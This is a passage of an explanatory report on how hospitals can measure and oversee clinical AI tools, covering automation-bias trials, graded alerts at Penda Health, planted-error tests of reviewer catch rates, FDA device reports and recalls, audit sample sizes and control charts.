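The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* makes clear that both groups in the trial could use AI. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice leads to worse decisions than right advice, even among trained physicians who are free to ignore it. The newsletter presents the drop as an effect of using AI, but the trial did not test whether the physicians would have done better without it.

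In a study that Tajima also describes, 223 physicians and nurses judged whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. Correct AI advice raised the odds of a right answer about tenfold, while wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy.

### Does showing the reasoning help?

A reviewer who can see an AI's reasoning might notice where it goes wrong, or might find the wrong answer more convincing. Early evidence was discouraging. In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from a systematically biased AI, which was not a language model. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the biased advice made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations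 contained errors.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test with a language model in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. A control group had no AI. The other three groups saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses, or with step-by-step reasoning.

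| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis | 75% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for its first choice | 63.3% to 80.0% for its first choice |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as without it, so these results do not show that the reasoning helped them catch errors or made them trust wrong answers more. The evidence is limited because GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases when it wrote out its reasoning.

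Radiologists who saw the reasoning were still the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the control group and 7.2 above those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 gave more correct answers in that format and radiologists accepted the correct ones more often. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference.

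When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis with an incorrect explanation, radiologists in the reasoning group followed that diagnosis 94.0% of the time. This led them to the correct diagnosis, but a reviewer who approves a whole note because its conclusion is right may let a false statement into the patient's file.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* similarly reports that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians, but that biased answers greatly reduced the benefit and adding the model's reasoning did not restore it.

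Other choices about presentation may matter more. *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) asks whether a tool should show doctors a long list of possible diagnoses or only the most likely ones. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists who saw five options were the most likely to follow the tool's first choice when it was wrong. The researchers suggest a list may look complete, so readers stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on it.

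### Showing sources and answering first

A hospital could show reviewers the passages behind an AI's answer instead of its reasoning, or ask them to reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, combined both methods. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and they could change their own answer.

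Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, a ratio of nearly five to one. The result is less reassuring for a hospital that relies on physicians to catch the AI's mistakes.

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of these, the physician had the right answer before seeing CORA's, and in 31 of those 48 the physician kept it. In the other 44, the physician had also started with a wrong answer, and never changed to the right one. The catch rate was therefore 31 out of 92, or 34%, well below the break-even rate of 45%. This was partly because the questions were hard, as physicians initially had the right answer to only about half of them.

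The sources seemed to make a large difference in the 48 decisions where the physician's first answer was right. Physicians who thought no source supported CORA's wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases (92%). Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23 (35%).

This does not prove that the sources misled the physicians. The researchers did not randomly vary which sources physicians saw, and a physician who was sure of her answer may have judged the sources for the other answer more harshly. Every physician saw sources, so the study also can't show whether physicians would have caught more errors without them.

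Ratings of the sources could still help a hospital decide what to check twice. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions. By majority vote, 38 of CORA's answers had no supporting source, and 13 of those were wrong. Only 11 of the other 154 answers were wrong. A second check of the unsupported answers, a fifth of the total, would have covered more than half of the errors. The other 11 errors are more worrying because their sources looked convincing.

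Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer still sometimes abandoned right answers. They might have made more errors if they had seen the AI's answer first, but the study had no such group. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions helped more when doctors saw them before forming their own ideas. Requiring reviewers to answer first could therefore limit the harm from bad advice but lose some of the benefit of good advice.

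The rule usefully records what the reviewer thought before the AI influenced her. But it suits diagnosis better than summaries, because a doctor who has to first read a whole letter and write her own summary gains little from the tool.

### Graded alerts in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tested the opposite arrangement, in which an AI checks clinicians' work. The results show how busy staff respond to warnings, but not how often reviewers catch AI errors.

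*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's entries during a visit. A green mark means that it found no concern. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert has to be acknowledged before the clinician can continue, but she makes the final decision.

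The developers set the boundaries between the colours mainly with examples in the prompt. They made missing vital signs a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. In early tests, the tool also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but the alerts were very frequent and clinicians may start to ignore a tool that interrupts them too often, so the developers relaxed the rule.

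In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran without showing its alerts. Korom and colleagues measured how many of 39,849 visits were "left in red", meaning that the tool's last check of some part of the visit was still red. At first, 35% to 40% of visits were left in red in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had changed little.

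Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, had respected colleagues coach the staff, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Because the technical fixes and the coaching came close together, the study can't separate their effects.

Independent physicians who read a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were 6% and 4% and could have been due to chance. The typical visit was longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

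Clinicians were sometimes right to leave an alert unresolved. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits left in red for the diagnosis. They also found one in 21% of the visits that ended in green, so a clinician who stopped checking whenever she saw green would miss many errors.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial at Penda with no additional incentives to use the tool. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4%, so clinicians often disregarded good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. People can make both mistakes, and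 a reviewer who has learned to dismiss frequent warnings may also dismiss a correct one about an AI's output.

The trial found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans but no clear benefit to patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. A co-author told Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment failures are rare in primary care.

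### Planting known errors

A hospital cannot learn from these experiments what share of errors its own reviewers catch, and counting their corrections is not enough. For example, clinicians at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland say they often have to correct notes drafted by an AI scribe, according to OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals*, a machine-written summary of news reports. Their corrections show that they catch some errors, but not how many they miss.

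A hospital can estimate the catch rate by planting errors. Suppose it takes 50 correct summaries, changes one fact in each, and mixes them into the reviewers' normal work. If reviewers correct 35, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 81%. The whole interval is above 45%, which is encouraging. But the hospital has to repeat the test after raising the threshold, because the extra work may lower the rate.

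In this test, the software must stop every planted error from reaching a patient's file, even if the reviewer approves it. The hospital should score the version that the reviewer saves, because a reviewer can spot an error and still save the wrong text, as the summariser in London did with the false diagnosis. Staff should know that the hospital runs such tests, but not which outputs are part of one.

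Planted errors should resemble the tool's real errors. If they are all obvious, such as a hysterectomy in a man's record, the measured catch rate will be too high. Planting too many can also distort the rate, because reviewers who find errors more often may become more alert than usual. For example, adding 50 planted errors to a month's 1,000 reviewed outputs would raise the share of wrong outputs from 8% to about 12%. Spreading the test over several months reduces this problem.

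The results can also help set a limit on workload. At four minutes each, 67 hours a month is enough for about 1,000 checks. If planted errors show that the catch rate falls to 40% when reviewers check 2,500 outputs in the same time, they should go back to 1,000 and choose the riskiest ones. But if it falls only to 50%, they will correct 62 or 63 errors, compared with 56 when they check 1,000 outputs, so the faster checking is better.

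### When imperfect review beats none

A reviewer who misses most errors can still be useful. With a catch rate of 34%, staff would correct about 27 of the 80 errors in the lowest-scoring group of outputs, and without review they would correct none. This argument holds only if they don't introduce too many new errors. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate, and s the share of correct outputs that reviewers make wrong, review reduces the number of errors when

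p × c > (1 − p) × s

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did not meet this condition. They ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, but with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where CORA was right. CORA's answers were correct 87.5% of the time, while the physicians who had seen them were correct 82.6% of the time. The language model alone also outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment.

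These were exam-style questions and selected cases, but a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and ask about things the AI never saw. Checking a summary against a letter is also easier, and reviewers seem less likely to introduce errors into a correct summary when they have the letter.

The condition is easiest to meet where errors are common. If staff catch 34% of errors, they would correct about 27 of the 80 in the lowest-scoring group of 1,000 outputs, so review reduces errors as long as they spoil fewer than about 3% of the 920 correct outputs. Among the 7,500 outputs that score above 0.90, they would correct about 25 of the 75 errors, so review does more harm than good if they spoil more than about 0.3% of the correct outputs. This assumes that introducing an error is as harmful as missing one, and the hospital also has to account for staff time.

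Review can also do harm if it makes other people less careful. Suppose a pharmacist normally catches half of the wrong doses in AI-drafted prescriptions. The hospital then adds a doctor who catches 34%, and the pharmacist, seeing her signature, checks less closely and catches only 10% of the rest. The share of wrong doses that reach patients would rise from 50% to about 59% (0.66 × 0.90).

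## What can reviews, logs and raised thresholds show about safety?

After an incident, a hospital can explain the error, fix the software, test the fix and have people check more outputs. These steps usually support a much narrower claim than that the tool is safe, though managers may then say it is.

### Four claims about safety

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does work after an incident supply it? |
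|---|---|---|
| This failure can happen | One confirmed case | Yes |
| This fix stops this case | Replays of the case with and without the fix, on the same model version | Yes, if someone saved the old version |
| This kind of error is now rarer | Error rates from comparable samples before and after the fix | Rarely |
| The system is safe | An agreed limit on harm, and evidence that all errors together stay below it | No |

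In the constructed D-dimer case, the false result showed that the assistant can invent a test result, and the replays supported the claim that recording the test as "not done" prevents the error for that patient. Neither showed how often the assistant would invent a result for the next thousand patients.

Calling the assistant safe would also require evidence about omissions, wrong doses and unnoticed errors. Someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable, preferably by comparing the tool with the care patients would get without it. For example, an AI scribe that makes serious errors in 1% of notes might be safer than tired doctors who make them in 2%.

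Raising the review threshold can reduce the number of errors that reach patients, but it does not change how often the tool is wrong, so a hospital has to measure the two separately.

### A surgical device with more reports after AI

Regulators hold the largest collections of reports about medical AI. Most of these reports concern scanners, monitors and similar devices, not language models, but reports about AI scribes would be hard to interpret for the same reasons.

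Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examined reports on TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA, the US regulator, received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years TruDi was on the market before its maker added AI in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients who had strokes have sued.

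Reports per year rose about ninefold, from about 2.7 (eight in three years) to about 25 (100 in roughly four years), so the longer period after the change explains little of the increase. But Reuters does not give the number of operations. If surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, reports per operation would not have changed. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt people to report problems they would once have ignored, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

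Even if the system did become more dangerous, the AI may not be the cause. The AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and plots a route between two points. Most of the reported injuries allegedly involved wrong information about the instruments' position, which could have come from another part of the system. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence of a causal link.

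The company is right that the reports do not establish cause, but a ninefold increase is a good reason to investigate. Investigators would need the number of operations before and after the change, the system's logs of where it placed the instruments, and the trend in reports about similar devices without AI.

The number of failures counted can also depend on who reviews the reports. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. The company has an interest in a low count and declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so an outsider can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

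### Recalls of AI devices

A company recalls a device to remove it or correct it, often with a software update. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA with its recall records. They found 182 recalls, which affected 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls.

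Seventy-nine of the 182 recalls (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance. Lee and colleagues found that this share was about double that for all devices authorised under similar rules. Reuters instead describes the recall rate itself as about double. AI devices may not have more recalls overall. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that companies recalled 5.8% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023, a lower rate than for other devices that took the same route to market.

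Part of the difference in timing may also come from the age of the devices. Many AI devices are new, and one that has been on sale for 18 months can't yet have had a recall in its third year. Lee and colleagues accounted for this in a survival analysis and estimated the chance of a first recall at 3.4% in the first year and about 3.1% over the next two years combined. The risk still seems highest early on, though this doesn't establish that AI devices are worse than others in this respect.

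In this study, devices with no reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at largely the same devices and found that 7.8% of those without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The gap was much less certain once they accounted for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the plausible ranges overlapped heavily.

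Ren and colleagues counted 43 recalled devices out of 903, while Lee and colleagues counted 60 out of 950. The two teams used different cut-off dates and different methods of matching records. Neither total measures harm, because a careful company may recall a device for a fault that another company would ignore.

### Missing reports and missing denominators

Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's database of incident reports and safety notices from 18 European countries for warnings about each device. They found none for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by device and maker name, so they may have missed some warnings, but a hospital that watched only these sources could have had no warning of about half the recalls.

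Many incidents never enter a database. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (Trujillo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that official records leave out more than 95% of the safety events documented in patients' charts. The estimate covers medical care in general, so the share for AI errors could be higher or lower. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* notes that health facilities submit about 0.5% of the device reports in the FDA's database, and voluntary reporters about 0.7%. Nearly all the rest come from manufacturers, so the number of reports about a product depends heavily on how diligently its manufacturer files them. AI scribes and other software outside the legal definition of a device may not appear at all.

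The reports that do exist often lack basic facts. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. Two reports were classified as deaths, but both stated that the death was unrelated to the device. In another case, the maker reported an injury after a heart scan falsely reassured a patient, then found that a human analyst, not the software, had made the mistake.

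Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). Babic and colleagues attribute more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but the four most-reported product types in their table account for only 82%. Either way, a few products account for most of the reports, so we can learn very little from the total about AI devices in general. The makers of the first two products may just be more careful about reporting, so their products are not necessarily the worst.

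To compare products, regulators need a denominator, the number of times people used each one. If one scribe has 50 reports from a million notes and another has 5 from 10,000, the second has fewer reports but ten times the rate. An event log supplies this denominator for one hospital, but no regulator's database supplies it for a whole country. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, found that most regulators' databases don't even identify which devices use AI.

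Pooled reports are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. Babic and colleagues describe two reports that a remote patient-monitoring platform had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Two reports can't establish a rate, but they are enough reason for any hospital using the platform to test its alerts.

Patterns across reports can also suggest where to look. Among 266 reports on machine-learning devices from 2015 to 2021, 82% involved problems with the data going into the device. Only 7% involved the way people used it, but these were about four times as likely to describe harm. This may mean misuse is especially dangerous, or that people rarely report misuse unless it hurts someone.

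Better data may come from a project that ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, announced in November 2026. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), the FDA has contracted ECRI to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform over time in hospitals. ECRI is still recruiting hospitals and has given no timetable.

### No errors in 3,000 uses

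A hospital that counts how often it uses an AI tool still has to allow for errors that nobody detects. Suppose an AI scribe writes 3,000 notes after a fix, and staff find no errors. If staff would have noticed every error, the approximation used for the replay tests gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

If staff detect only one error in five, those 3,000 notes provide as much information as 600 notes with perfect detection:

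3 / (3,000 × 0.2) = 0.005

The upper bound is then 0.5%, so the notes could plausibly contain about 15 errors that nobody found. The hospital can estimate the share of errors it detects by planting known errors or comparing two independent searches.

The bound applies only to the conditions in which the hospital collected the notes. If all 3,000 came from routine check-ups, they provide little evidence about how the scribe would perform in an emergency department, where people interrupt one another.

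### A bad month and the month after

Hospitals tend to act after unusually bad periods, which makes almost any change look effective. Suppose a clinic averages four incidents a month, has nine in May and raises its review threshold on 1 June. Even if the change does nothing, the clinic should expect about four incidents in June, and a manager might report a 56% fall.

If a clinic averages four incidents a month, and they occur independently at a steady rate, it will have nine or more in about 2% of months by chance. A company with 50 such clinics should therefore expect about one of them to have a month that bad in any given month. If the company gives each of these clinics extra training, nearly all of them will appear to improve afterwards, even if the training has no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

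May could also have been the start of a real problem that the higher threshold then solved. To find out, the clinic could compare itself with other clinics that had a similarly bad month and changed nothing. If there are none, it can compare its average before May with its average over several months after the change.

Even this takes time. At the old rate, the clinic would expect 12 incidents in three months. It would see six or fewer by chance only about 5% of the time, so a total that low would be fairly good evidence of improvement. But if the change had halved the rate, the clinic would still have only about a 60% chance of seeing six or fewer.

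### How many outputs an audit needs

Random audits avoid the problem of unreported errors, but they need large samples. Suppose a hospital wants to show that a tool's error rate has fallen from 2% to 1%. A standard formula gives the number of outputs to audit in each period:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates before and after the change. The factor 7.85 gives the hospital an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂ and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. With rates of 0.02 and 0.01, n is about 2,300.

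Each audit would take about 153 hours at four minutes per output. If the hospital checked only 300 outputs each time, it would expect to find six errors before the change and three after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Rarer errors need even larger audits. To show a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, the hospital would need to audit about 23,500 outputs in each period. Few hospitals could audit that many for one serious kind of error, such as an invented test result. Ten hospitals with the same tool could share the work, or one hospital could use software to search every output for that error, as the reviewers did with the D-dimer results.

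### When the count misleads

Raising a threshold changes which outputs people look at, so it can change the apparent error rate even if the tool is as reliable as before. This happens in the worked example for setting a threshold, which has 10,000 outputs a month and a catch rate of 70%.

| Measure | Threshold of 0.80 | Threshold of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all outputs that are wrong | 2% | 2% |
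| Share of reviewed outputs that are wrong | 8% | 5% |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 56 | 87 or 88 |
| Errors that nobody corrects | 144 | 112 or 113 |

A manager who looked only at reviewed outputs would think the tool had become more accurate, while one who counted corrections might think it had become worse. The last row is the one that matters to patients, and the hospital can fill it in only by auditing outputs that nobody reviewed.

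Closer scrutiny can also increase recorded incidents while care improves. Suppose 100 errors reach patients each month and staff report 20 of them. The hospital then fixes a fault and adds a button that makes reporting easier. If 60 errors then reach patients each month and staff report half of them, reports rise from 20 to 30 even though 40% fewer errors reach patients. If managers treat the extra reports as a sign of worse care, staff will learn to file fewer.

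A model update can make a before-and-after comparison impossible to interpret. If the hospital raises its threshold on 1 June and the vendor replaces the model on 10 June, a lower rate of harm in July could be due to either change. The event log would show which version wrote each output, but not what the rate of harm would have been with the new version at the old threshold.

### Random audits and staggered changes

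The most useful audit samples at random from all outputs, regardless of their confidence scores or whether anyone reviewed them. Auditors check the model's original text and the version that staff saved against the source. The error rate in the original text measures the tool alone, and the rate in the saved version measures the tool and its reviewers together. A higher review threshold should lower only the error rate in the saved version.

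Auditors may become stricter with practice, which could hide an improvement. To prevent this, the hospital can mix outputs from before and after the change and conceal their dates.

Random audits alone can't separate the effect of a new threshold from that of a model update in the same month. To separate them, a hospital group can introduce the threshold at different sites at different times, in random order. Suppose six clinics use the same tool, and three have already raised their thresholds when the vendor updates the model. Errors in saved notes fall from 2% to 1% at those three and from 2% to 1.5% at the three still waiting. Half of the fall at the first three would probably have happened anyway, so the best estimate of the threshold's effect is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. With only six clinics, that estimate would be rough.

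Matching Michigan, an English programme to reduce bloodstream infections in intensive care units, shows why the waiting sites matter. Units joined in stages, and infections fell substantially. But infections were also falling in units that had not started yet, and the researchers concluded that the programme had probably coincided with a wider trend. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed much more of the fall to the programme. At Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, the comparison group showed no such trend.

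### Control charts and running totals

Monitoring can detect a problem that develops after a change. A control chart plots the number of incidents each month and sets a limit above which chance is an unlikely explanation. For counts of rare events, a common upper limit is the average plus three times its square root. For the clinic with an average of four, this is

4 + 3 × √4 = 10

The nine incidents in May fall within the limit, so the clinic had no strong evidence that its rate had changed. It should still have investigated each one. If the number of outputs varies a lot between months, the chart should show incidents per 1,000 outputs instead.

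Control charts are slow to detect small increases. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, finds them sooner by adding up the excess over several months. Suppose the clinic wants to know if its average rises from four incidents a month to six. Each month it adds the number of incidents to a running total and subtracts five, which is halfway between the two rates. The clinic resets the total to zero if it goes negative and investigates if it reaches eight.

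| Month | Incidents | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 |

No month exceeds the control chart's limit of ten, but the running total (CUSUM) triggers an investigation in the sixth month. If the true average rose to six, the CUSUM would take about eight months on average to raise an alarm, compared with almost two years for the control chart. The CUSUM also raises more false alarms, about one every 14 years instead of one every 29.

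Both methods work better with errors from random audits than with reported incidents, because a campaign to encourage reporting could set off an alarm even if errors had not increased. Someone also has to act on an alarm. According to Health Data Management, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, advises that before hospitals introduce a tool, they decide who has the authority to intervene. That means naming the person who can switch the tool off and the person who decides when it is safe to use again.

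### Running past incidents on each new version

A hospital can also run the inputs from past incidents through each new model version before using it. Running each of 30 saved cases ten times gives a good chance of finding a fault that has returned. Software can check the outputs in simple cases, such as an invented D-dimer result, and a clinician can read the rest.

Passing this test shows only that the new version handles those cases. If the vendor has seen them, it may have adjusted the prompt to suit them without fixing the general fault. The hospital should withhold some cases from the vendor and vary the others, for example by replacing the missing D-dimer test with a missing pregnancy test. The 300 runs also can't show that the error rate in ordinary use is at most 1%, because they repeat 30 unusual cases instead of sampling the hospital's patients.

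### Has learning from incidents reduced harm?

The main argument for investigating incidents is that the same fault can recur wherever the same software runs. A faulty prompt in a tool with 1,000 customers can affect patients at all of them, whereas a tired doctor's slip affects only her own patients. One good investigation could therefore prevent many further errors, provided the vendor tells its other customers.

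Aviation is the usual model for incident review. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report near misses confidentially since 1976, and investigators publish the causes of accidents so that every airline can learn from them. The rate of fatal accidents per flight has fallen greatly since then, but aircraft, navigation and training also improved, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from the reports.

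Anaesthesia is a closer comparison. In the 1980s, American reviewers studied legal claims from injured patients and found that many had been short of oxygen without anyone noticing in time. Continuous monitoring of blood oxygen became routine, and deaths from anaesthesia fell. But Moller and colleagues found no overall reduction in complications or deaths when they tested the monitors in a randomised trial of about 20,800 surgical patients, published in 1993. Staff with monitors diagnosed low oxygen about 19 times as often as staff without them, so a count of recorded incidents would have made the monitored patients look far worse off.

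Deaths from anaesthesia were already so rare that the trial's 20,800 patients were too few to detect a modest reduction, so the trial doesn't show that the monitors are useless. Hospitals adopted them largely because it was clear how they could prevent harm, and the same reasoning can justify a fix to a clinical AI tool. If a model generates results for tests that nobody did, it makes sense to take every displayed result from the laboratory system, even if the hospital could never audit enough outputs to measure the benefit.

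Critics often object that incident reviews address only failures people have already seen. Reviewers can reduce this problem by fixing the general fault, such as how the notes represent any missing test, rather than just the D-dimer line. But AI tools change faster than aircraft. A vendor can replace a model several times a year, and each version may fail in ways that past incidents don't cover. Hospitals therefore also need random audits and tests with deliberately difficult inputs, such as two letters that contradict each other.

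Some failures would never produce an incident report. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 have it. A doctor who sees one of the healthy patients has nothing to report, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance that the patient is healthy. Only someone who compares the predictions with the outcomes for all 100 patients can see the fault.
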